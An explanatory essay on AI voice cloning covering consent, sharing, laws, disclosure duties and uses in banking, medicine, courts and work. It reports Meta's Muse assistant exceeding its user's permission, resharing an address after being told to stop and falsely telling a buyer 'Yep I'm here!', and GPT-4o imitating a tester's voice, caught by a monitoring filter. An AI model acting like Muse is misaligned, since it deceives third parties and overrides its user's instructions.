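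Newer systems can clone a voice from short recordings made before the person became ill. The American congresswoman Jennifer Wexton had progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease that affects movement and speech. In July 2024 she addressed the House of Representatives using a clone of her voice that ElevenLabs had made from recordings of her earlier speeches.

People who know that a relative speaks through a computer don't need to judge whether the voice is real. They care whether it sounds like their relative, so a small flaw that makes the clone sound synthetic may not bother them. An unfamiliar accent might bother them much more, even if strangers took the clone for a human recording.

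Consent checks can block the people who have most reason to want a clone. Someone who can no longer speak can't read a verification phrase aloud, and someone whose speech has changed may read it correctly but still fail the comparison with an older recording. ElevenLabs lets users who fail the check contact its support team. This exception is sensible, but a fraudster could exploit it by pretending to be ill. For users who are ill, a doctor's letter or an agreement signed before the illness might be better evidence than a voice match.

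A clone made after the disease has affected a voice may not reproduce how the person now sounds. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) summarizes research by Bottalico and colleagues, who cloned 12 voices from about a minute of speech each. Six of the speakers had dysphonia, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. More than 60 listeners took part in three online experiments. They were better at identifying clones as synthetic when the original voice was dysphonic than when it was healthy, apparently because the software had smoothed out the disorder. In background noise, the dysphonic speakers' clones were also easier to understand than their real speech.

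The clone's extra clarity could help a user who wants a waiter to understand an order. The smoother voice is an inaccurate copy of the person's current speech. It might be closer to the voice their family remembers from before the illness, but the researchers didn't test this. They wanted to simulate voice disorders, for instance to train clinicians, and for that purpose the extra clarity was a fault. To test the clones as replacement voices, researchers would need recordings from before the illness and relatives willing to compare them with the clones.

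Users care about more than how closely a synthetic voice resembles their own. Niu and colleagues describe research in which people who rely on communication devices judged AI-generated voices partly by sound, but also by whether the voices represented their culture and language, gave them a sense of belonging and let them recognize themselves. They also cared about having control over how they expressed themselves. Stephen Hawking spoke for decades in an American-accented synthetic voice that was not copied from his own, and he kept it when better ones became available because he had come to identify with it. Someone who has used a device for years may similarly reject a clone of their old voice, even if their family considers it an excellent likeness.

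There is little direct evidence on how often users and families disagree. Relatives might miss the old voice most at first, while the user might care more about being understood. Researchers could ask them separately how much the clone sounds like the old voice and which voice they want the device to use, then ask again after a year, since their answers could change as they got used to the clone.

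Anyone who depends on a cloned voice also needs reliable access to it. ElevenLabs doesn't let users download a voice clone, and those who downgrade below its Creator plan can't use their professional clone until they upgrade again. Recreating the clone with another service would produce a slightly different voice, even from the same recordings. The company offers free licenses to people with ALS, but they still depend on it for access. Apple avoids part of this problem by keeping the voice on the user's own device.

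### Who may use the voice, for what and for how long

A recorded "yes" can't settle these questions in advance. Anna might lend her voice to the club for match announcements, to her children for bedtime stories, or to a public library of voices for anyone to use. If she leaves the club, she may want the announcements to stop, even though she was happy with them before.

According to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?*, owners can keep a professional clone to themselves, share it with their workspace, send a link or publish it in the company's Voice Library. Anyone who gets the link can add the voice to their own account, so Anna would be safer adding named colleagues to a workspace than sending a link to the club's group chat. Users can share instant clones only within a workspace.

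Owners who publish a voice earn money when paying customers use it. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) describes an optional filter meant to block prohibited kinds of text, though the company doesn't guarantee that it will. If an owner turns the filter on later, it applies only to people who add the voice after that. No setting in the addendum lets an owner allow children's stories but refuse advertisements.

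She could also find it hard to withdraw her voice later. ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?* explains that a withdrawn voice disappears from other people's accounts immediately if its owner set no notice period. Owners can instead promise between three months and two years of notice, and longer notice pays better. They can extend the period later but not shorten it.

If Anna had chosen two years and regretted it after a week, new users could not add her voice, but existing users could go on generating speech with it for the full two years and keep what they had made afterward. This is reasonable for an audiobook publisher halfway through a series, but alarming for Anna if one of those users is making speeches she finds offensive. A notice period with an exception for serious misuse would balance these interests better. ElevenLabs reserves the right to remove any shared voice, but the voice's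 owner cannot make that decision.

With OpenAI's system, the customer who creates the clone controls it through the company's software. OpenAI's guide mentions deleted and revoked voices but gives no procedure for a speaker who isn't the customer. A hired actor would therefore need a contract specifying when the customer must delete the clone, and a way to check whether the customer has done so.

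Voice owners also need to think about what happens to their clones after they die. A woman with ALS may want her children to keep messages she recorded with her clone, yet hate the idea of anyone using it to generate new speech after her death. "You may keep my voice" could mean either, so she would have to specify which uses she allows.

### Laws on digital replicas

Lawmakers call a realistic computer-made version of a person's voice or appearance a "digital replica." Consumer Reports' *Tell FTC to protect everyone from AI voice deepfakes* (March 2025) noted that no US federal law specifically prohibited cloning a voice without consent. General fraud laws still applied, and the Take It Down Act, signed two months later, covers intimate images made or shared without consent. State laws provide much of the other protection.

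Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says it protects people against strangers who clone their voices and profit from them. The law can also apply to companies that supply a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorization. A general cloning service could argue that most of its customers have permission, so the law may not cover a service that just does too little to check for consent.

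Pennsylvania and Washington adopted criminal laws in 2025 against forged digital likenesses used to defraud or harm people. Because these laws depend on the purpose, a friend who clones Anna's voice for a harmless joke may not break them, even though she never agreed. The Consumer Federation of America cites both laws, along with the Tennessee law, in its draft complaint against Speechify.

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, addresses vague consent in contracts that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. A term allowing this is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person was not represented by a lawyer or union. New York has a similar law. A spoken consent sentence like OpenAI's, which names no uses, would not by itself meet the description requirement.

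Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act generally requires companies to get written consent before collecting a "voiceprint", and it lets people sue over violations. ElevenLabs doesn't let Illinois residents publish voices in its library. The company doesn't say why, but the risk of such lawsuits is a likely reason.

In the European Union, a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data. When a company relies on consent to process it, people must be able to withdraw that consent as easily as they gave it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A two-year notice period is hard to reconcile with this rule. ElevenLabs states that its library terms don't limit anyone's rights under privacy law. But a company may have a legal basis other than consent, such as a contract, so a European voice owner might not be able to end the use immediately.

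The NO FAKES Act, the main proposal for a US federal law, would give people a right to control digital replicas of themselves. The version introduced in 2025 would require a license from a living adult to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. The bill was still in Congress in November 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft (2026).

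## An assistant that speaks as its user

Consent checks apply only to clones that somebody sets out to make, but an assistant can also copy a user's voice without being asked. GPT-4o takes in and produces speech with a single neural network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, on rare occasions during testing, the model answered in a voice like the user's own. In a clip that OpenAI published, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

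OpenAI doesn't explain what caused this, but GPT-4o's design suggests a possible reason. The model produces audio by continuing the conversation so far, which contains the user's voice as well as the assistant's. If it generates the wrong speaker's turn, it may continue the user's side in the user's voice. VALL-E deliberately clones voices in much the same way.

OpenAI trained the model to answer only in preset voices made with voice actors. It also added a program that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice isn't the selected one. This check is easier than a bank's voice check because the program has to recognize only a few voices that OpenAI already knows well, and it can reject any other voice, however human it sounds.

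In OpenAI's internal tests, the program caught every "meaningful" deviation, and about one in 25 of its warnings in English conversations was false. The company doesn't say how different a voice had to be to count as a meaningful deviation. As with banks' detectors, false warnings would make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary use, because real deviations are rare. OpenAI says the check may cut off conversations unnecessarily when people aren't speaking English.

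Consumer assistants still generally speak in preset voices that users pick from a menu. OpenAI lets approved business customers build assistants that speak in a cloned voice, with the voice owner's recorded consent.

### When the assistant sounds like the listener

The tester in OpenAI's clip could hear the voice change in the middle of a reply. An assistant that used the listener's voice from the start might be harder to recognize, since few people in the robot experiment noticed their own cloned voice unprompted. It might also influence the listener more than an ordinary assistant would.

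*AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* reports five online experiments with German participants. In the first, 94 people listened to pairs of men's voices and rated how different the two sounded. Their ratings agreed moderately with the similarity of the speaker embeddings (a typical correlation of 0.37). The researchers then used embeddings to find voices close to each participant's own, which participants found more likable and trustworthy than dissimilar ones. All the voices were recordings of real people, so differences in synthesis quality can't explain the preference, as they might have in the robot experiment, but no participant heard a copy of their own voice.

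A similar voice may also be more persuasive. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun describes a study of *Shark Tank*, a television program on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Hyun's team compared the investors' voices with the entrepreneurs', and Hyun says that similarity in timbre mattered even after accounting for gender and pitch. But people who sound alike may also share a region or a social background, which could lead an investor to favor an entrepreneur. The team's experiments with AI voices are better evidence, because researchers can change a synthetic voice without changing the person behind it.

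For a second study, of the fundraising site Kickstarter, the team couldn't obtain the backers' voices, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to everybody. The German experiments cast some doubt on this substitute, since participants found average voices no more likable or trustworthy than distinctive ones.

Hyun suspects that a voice too close to the listener's own might become creepy, and notes that the AI voices in the team's experiments resembled the participants' voices but weren't exact copies. If Hyun is right, the most persuasive voice would be one that people find pleasantly familiar but don't recognize as their own. VoiceMorph's blends would be a good way to test this, by asking participants how much they trust each voice instead of how much it sounds like them. For now, an assistant limited to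 preset voices can't exploit the effect, even if OpenAI adopted the limit for other reasons.

People can also come to treat a synthetic voice as theirs when it doesn't resemble their own. Payne, Addlesee and colleagues (2024), in *Self-ownership, not self-production, modulates bias and agency over a synthesised voice*, gave people a new synthetic voice. Forty-four of them used it to communicate with a partner in an online game, while another 44 only heard the voices briefly. Both groups responded to the new voice more as their own, and felt more control over it, than they did with voices that belonged to other people. The researchers had expected these effects to be stronger in the players, but they were similar in both groups.

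Payne and colleagues conclude that merely owning a voice may be enough. With 44 people in each group, they would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so using the voice may still have a smaller effect. The result also fits Kirk and Cunningham's experiment, in which a label alone could link a voice to "you". Someone whose assistant speaks in "their" voice may therefore feel that the speech is theirs even when the software chose the words, though the listener has no such feeling to go by.

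### "Yep I'm here!"

An assistant can pass for its user without a cloned voice. The Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how the technology reviewer Matt Robb let Meta's Muse assistant answer buyers on Facebook Marketplace. He was selling a keyboard from his home in Toronto and had given the assistant his address as the pickup location.

Muse accepted an offer below the asking price and sent the address to the buyer, Usman. Usman drove there with his wife and daughter and sent a message from outside. Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the sale. The messages came from his account, used the first person, and did not indicate that software had written them. Robb said that he later told Muse to stop sharing the address, but that it did so again when he tested it with friends.

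This is one incident, told mostly from Robb's side, but it shows that a user's general permission can cover very little of what an assistant says in the user's name. Robb had agreed to let the assistant handle his messages, but he hadn't accepted the price, and he wasn't upstairs. Usman was mistaken about almost everything that mattered to him, even though he correctly identified the account as Robb's.

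### What the developers allow

OpenAI's rules leave much of the decision to the user. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told its models that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties by making false statements or withholding important information. That would cover Usman. But users could override the rule, though only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also warned that using a model's output to mislead others might break its usage policies.

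OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, announced the current version, which is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a third, care, includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Those affected include people who receive calls from somebody's assistant.

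The new values don't seem to have changed which instructions take priority. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the new Spec with an older version and found that the ranking of instructions was essentially the same and that users could still explicitly override user-level principles. It isn't obvious what counts as explicit. If Anna types "ring my mother as me", she has clearly asked the assistant to speak for her, but she hasn't said whether it should hide that it is an AI.

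The current Spec does address the kind of mistake Muse made. Under a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that followed this rule wouldn't accept a lower price just because Robb would probably have taken it.

Loupia (2026) gives another example in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model should leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in a different conversation. That is surely right, but it is an easy case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult ones. It would be difficult if a colleague wrote back, "Are you pregnant?", and the assistant was replying as the user. A denial would be a lie in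 the user's name and a refusal to answer might reveal the pregnancy, so the assistant would do better to leave that message to the user.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using someone's voice or realistic image without consent in a way that could confuse others about what is authentic. This protects Anna if a stranger copies her voice, but it doesn't protect her mother from being confused by an assistant that Anna has authorized to use it. OpenAI's documentation for its speech software also requires developers to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated.

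Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using its models' output to convince people that they are communicating with a human when they are not. If Claude drafts an email and Anna reads and sends it, that is presumably fine, because her colleagues are still communicating with her. An assistant that conducted the whole exchange under her name would probably violate the policy unless it identified itself. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and that it should be honest with the other side when it negotiates for a user.

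Google's policy on generative AI forbids impersonating a person, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure, whether or not the person consented. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that booked appointments by phone and said "um" like a human caller. The criticism that followed showed how much recipients might care about disclosure, and Google promised that the system would identify itself. Its newer service for phoning shops about prices begins each call by saying that it is an automated system calling for a user.

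### What the law requires

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. One of them covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Companies that violate the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

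Companies must also add a machine-readable mark to synthetic audio, pictures, video and text. Anna's mother can't hear this mark on the phone. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market in August until December 2, 2026, to add it.

Another part of Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on whether the person copied has consented, so a company that uses a clone of its chief executive to record announcements would have to disclose it even if the chief executive agreed. The duty doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Anna breaks no rule if she types a birthday message and sends it to her mother in her own cloned voice. But if an assistant phones her mother and holds a conversation, the company that supplies it seems to have a duty,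 because her mother is interacting with the system.

Under US law, callers who use an AI-generated voice generally need the consent of the person they are calling, except in an emergency. In February 2024, weeks after the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that such a voice is "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, and up to three times as much if the caller broke the law deliberately.

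This wouldn't do much for Anna's mother, though it sounds strict. The FCC has long treated giving someone a phone number as consent to ordinary calls from that person, and a court might apply the same reasoning to calls from a daughter's assistant. The rules also require an artificial-voice message to state who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is artificial, so "Hi Mum, it's Anna" might be enough. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices, but it doesn't seem to have adopted a final rule. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law, so judges may disagree about which AI calls the law covers.

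A California law comes closer to covering the keyboard sale. It forbids using a bot to promote a sale or influence a vote when communicating online with someone in the state, if the intent is to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. But Robb's buyer was in Toronto, and it would be hard to show that Robb or Meta meant to mislead him. The law works better against a company that gives its sales bot a human name and tells it to deny being a bot.

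### Whose permission counts

People have long let others speak for them. Executives sign letters their assistants wrote, politicians deliver speeches by professional writers, and interpreters say "I" when they mean someone else. Recipients mostly want to know whether the person endorses the message. If Anna has approved a message cancelling tomorrow's match, parents are right to believe it, and it doesn't matter to them whether she spoke it, typed it or delegated it. On this view, the user's consent is enough. A warning on every message would irritate people and imply that something was wrong.

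This argument is good for the message but weak for the voice. Unlike a letter Anna has signed, a phone call in her voice suggests that she is speaking at that moment. A listener infers that she is awake, can hear the reply, and probably isn't in trouble. Anna can give up her own right to object to a clone, but not her mother's interest in not being misled. Her mother may be unable to protect that interest herself, since she might not hear the difference between the clone and Anna.

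Requiring the assistant to tell the recipient what it is solves most of this, and saying "This is Anna's assistant, using her voice" takes only a few seconds. The recipient can then ask for Anna, decide how much to reveal, or carry on if the matter is trivial. Disclosure is meant to keep honest calls from misleading people, and perhaps from teaching them that a strange request in a familiar voice is normal. It can't stop fraudsters, who will leave it out.

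Companies have a reason to resist disclosure, because it can change what recipients do. In a 2019 study by Luo, Tong and colleagues, a chatbot phoned customers of a Chinese financial company to offer them loans. Without disclosure, it sold as well as the company's skilled employees. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. The researchers attribute the fall to customers seeing the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The customers may have underestimated it, but a company can hardly argue that disclosure is unimportant when it changes so many people's decisions.

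Telling people that they are dealing with a clone also has limits. An employee whose manager sends a clone to a performance review can't easily object, even after being told. Some institutions also use a person's voice or presence as a safeguard, which a clone defeats whether or not it is disclosed. These are reasons for assistants to refuse to speak as their users in certain settings, even when the user insists.

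Refusing also has drawbacks. An assistant may misjudge the setting, and a user it turns away can find a less careful tool. A blanket refusal would most harm people who can't speak without a synthetic voice. Developers could reduce these problems by letting an assistant that refuses to imitate its user still help in other ways, such as phoning on Anna's behalf under its own name.

### A bank's voice check

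Anna may well think she is entitled to use her own clone to get into her account. She is the customer, she wants the transfer, and nobody loses money. The journalist who broke into his Lloyds account with a clone of his voice also had every right to the account.

But the bank's software can't tell an authorized clone from a stolen one, because Anna's consent doesn't change the sound. If the bank adjusted its system to let customers' assistants through, it would let fraudsters through too. That would put other customers who rely on the same check at risk without their agreement. Anna would be at risk too, since anyone who took over her assistant would get a working copy of her voice along with her account details.

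Announcing the clone doesn't help with a voice check. A bank employee who heard "this is Anna's assistant" would have to ignore the voice match, so there would be no point in using her voice. An assistant should refuse to take a voice check as its user. The bank could instead let Anna authorize the assistant in her banking app, with its own login and a spending limit. She could then cancel the assistant's access without worrying about a voice she can't change.

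### A call to a parent

Anna should be allowed to send her mother a cheerful message in a clone of her own voice, because the risk is small and families can make their own arrangements. If her mother knows that Anna sometimes uses an assistant for this and likes hearing Anna's voice, one conversation about it may be better than an announcement on every call.

Without that conversation, the assistant could undermine her mother's best defense against fraud, which is to call Anna directly. In the Nautilus article, a mother in California wired $5,400 to a caller who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. When the daughter didn't appear at the agreed pick-up spot, the mother realized it was a scam, phoned her and found she was at work. That check works because the daughter answers her own phone. If Anna's assistant answered in Anna's voice, her mother would think she had reached Anna.

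The assistant might be honest and still give the wrong answer. A parent who calls back usually asks "Are you all right?" or "Where are you?", and an assistant may know neither. Muse told Usman that Robb was at home when he wasn't. An assistant that gave Anna's mother a similar reply during a real emergency could stop her from getting help. It should say at once that it isn't Anna, and it shouldn't guess about her safety or whereabouts, even when a guess would make the message sound more natural.

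A code word would make matters worse if Anna had told it to her assistant, because her mother would hear Anna's voice give the correct word and have no reason to ask anything else.

### A courtroom or a doctor's office

In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself before a New York appeals court, played a video in which an AI-generated man began to argue his case. When one of the judges asked whether the man was his lawyer, Dewald said he had generated him. The judge said she didn't appreciate being misled and ordered the video stopped. The court had allowed Dewald to submit a video, but he hadn't told it that he had used AI. According to the Associated Press, he had first tried to make a digital copy of himself.

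If Dewald had succeeded in making a convincing clone of himself, the judges might have noticed nothing, because it would have looked like what they had agreed to watch. They questioned what they saw and objected because the face was a stranger's.

With the court's permission, a disclosed clone could deliver a prepared legal argument, just as lawyers routinely deliver arguments that other people wrote. Testimony is harder to allow because a witness swears to tell the truth from memory, and lawyers test that memory with questions the witness hasn't seen. An assistant answering as Anna could only report or invent what she remembers. Even with her consent and an announcement to the court, its answers wouldn't be hers, so refusing is the right rule for sworn evidence.

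A doctor has another reason to want to hear the patient's actual voice, because breathlessness, slurring and hoarseness can all be symptoms. A clone made last year, when the patient was well, would have none of them. In the study by Bottalico and colleagues, cloning software seems to have smoothed out the voice disorders of real speakers. If Anna's assistant described her sore throat in her healthy voice, the doctor would get an accurate list of symptoms, but the voice would be misleading evidence of how ill she was.

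An assistant can openly book the appointment without raising any of these problems. For the consultation, it could pass on information that Anna had written, but it should let her answer the doctor's questions. Clinics that use AI to contact patients already have some duties too. Since January 2025, California has required many health providers to disclose when generative AI produced a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. In a phone call, the patient must hear this disclosure at the beginning and the end.

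### A work meeting

In May 2025, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had an AI avatar of himself deliver his opening remarks on a call with investors. The avatar identified itself as AI, and Yuan took questions live. This was sensible because he could check the script in advance, but if the avatar had answered questions, it could have committed him to something he had never considered.

Google Meet and Microsoft Teams use synthetic voices differently, translating what people say into another language in a voice that resembles theirs. The listener hears a clone, but the speaker is present and chose the words. Listeners mainly need to know that the speech is translated so they can ask about an odd phrase before blaming the speaker for it.

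An assistant that attends a meeting in Anna's place, with her face and voice, needs to be much more open about not being her. Her colleagues may tell it things they would tell only her, or take "yes, that's fine" as her agreement to a deadline. If they know it is an assistant, they can ask it to confirm with her. The Arup fraud also shows why a company would want a firm rule about money. An Arup employee trusted a video call full of people who looked like familiar colleagues, and if employees get used to meeting their colleagues' clones, they will be less likely to suspect a fake one. A company could let clearly labeled assistants present updates but forbid them to approve payments, even if the person they represent tells them to.

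The user's consent can also be doubtful, because an employer who asks staff to let assistants use their voices and faces has power over them. Even if Anna's colleagues know that she agreed, they don't know how freely, or whether she ever sees what her clone has said.

### A person who cannot speak

Someone with ALS who types a sentence and plays it in a cloned voice is speaking as themselves, because they chose the words and are taking part in the conversation. A rule that made them announce "this voice is AI-generated" would force them to reveal a disability to everyone they phoned. People who have learned to fear voice clones may also hang up when they hear the announcement.

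In 2024, the FCC proposed exempting people with a speech or hearing disability from its restrictions on artificial voices when they use AI or other technology to talk on the phone. Without an exemption, a law meant for robocalls could in principle apply to one of them calling a friend. The European rules are less of a burden here because the duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't cover someone using a clone for personal purposes.

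Recipients most need to know when the person whose voice they hear isn't choosing the words, rather than simply that the voice is synthetic. By that standard, a speech device needs no announcement in ordinary conversation, but an assistant that answers by itself does, whether or not its user can speak. A bank's voice check remains a problem even for someone who types every word, because the software can't tell who is typing. The bank would have to offer these customers another way to prove who they are.

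Typing is slow, so an assistant that suggests replies can help a user keep up with a conversation. If it displays several replies and waits, the user still decides what to say, though the options may influence the choice. If it answers first and lets the user correct it later, a nurse who asks "Are you in pain?" may hear "No, I'm fine" in the patient's own voice before the patient has had time to say otherwise.
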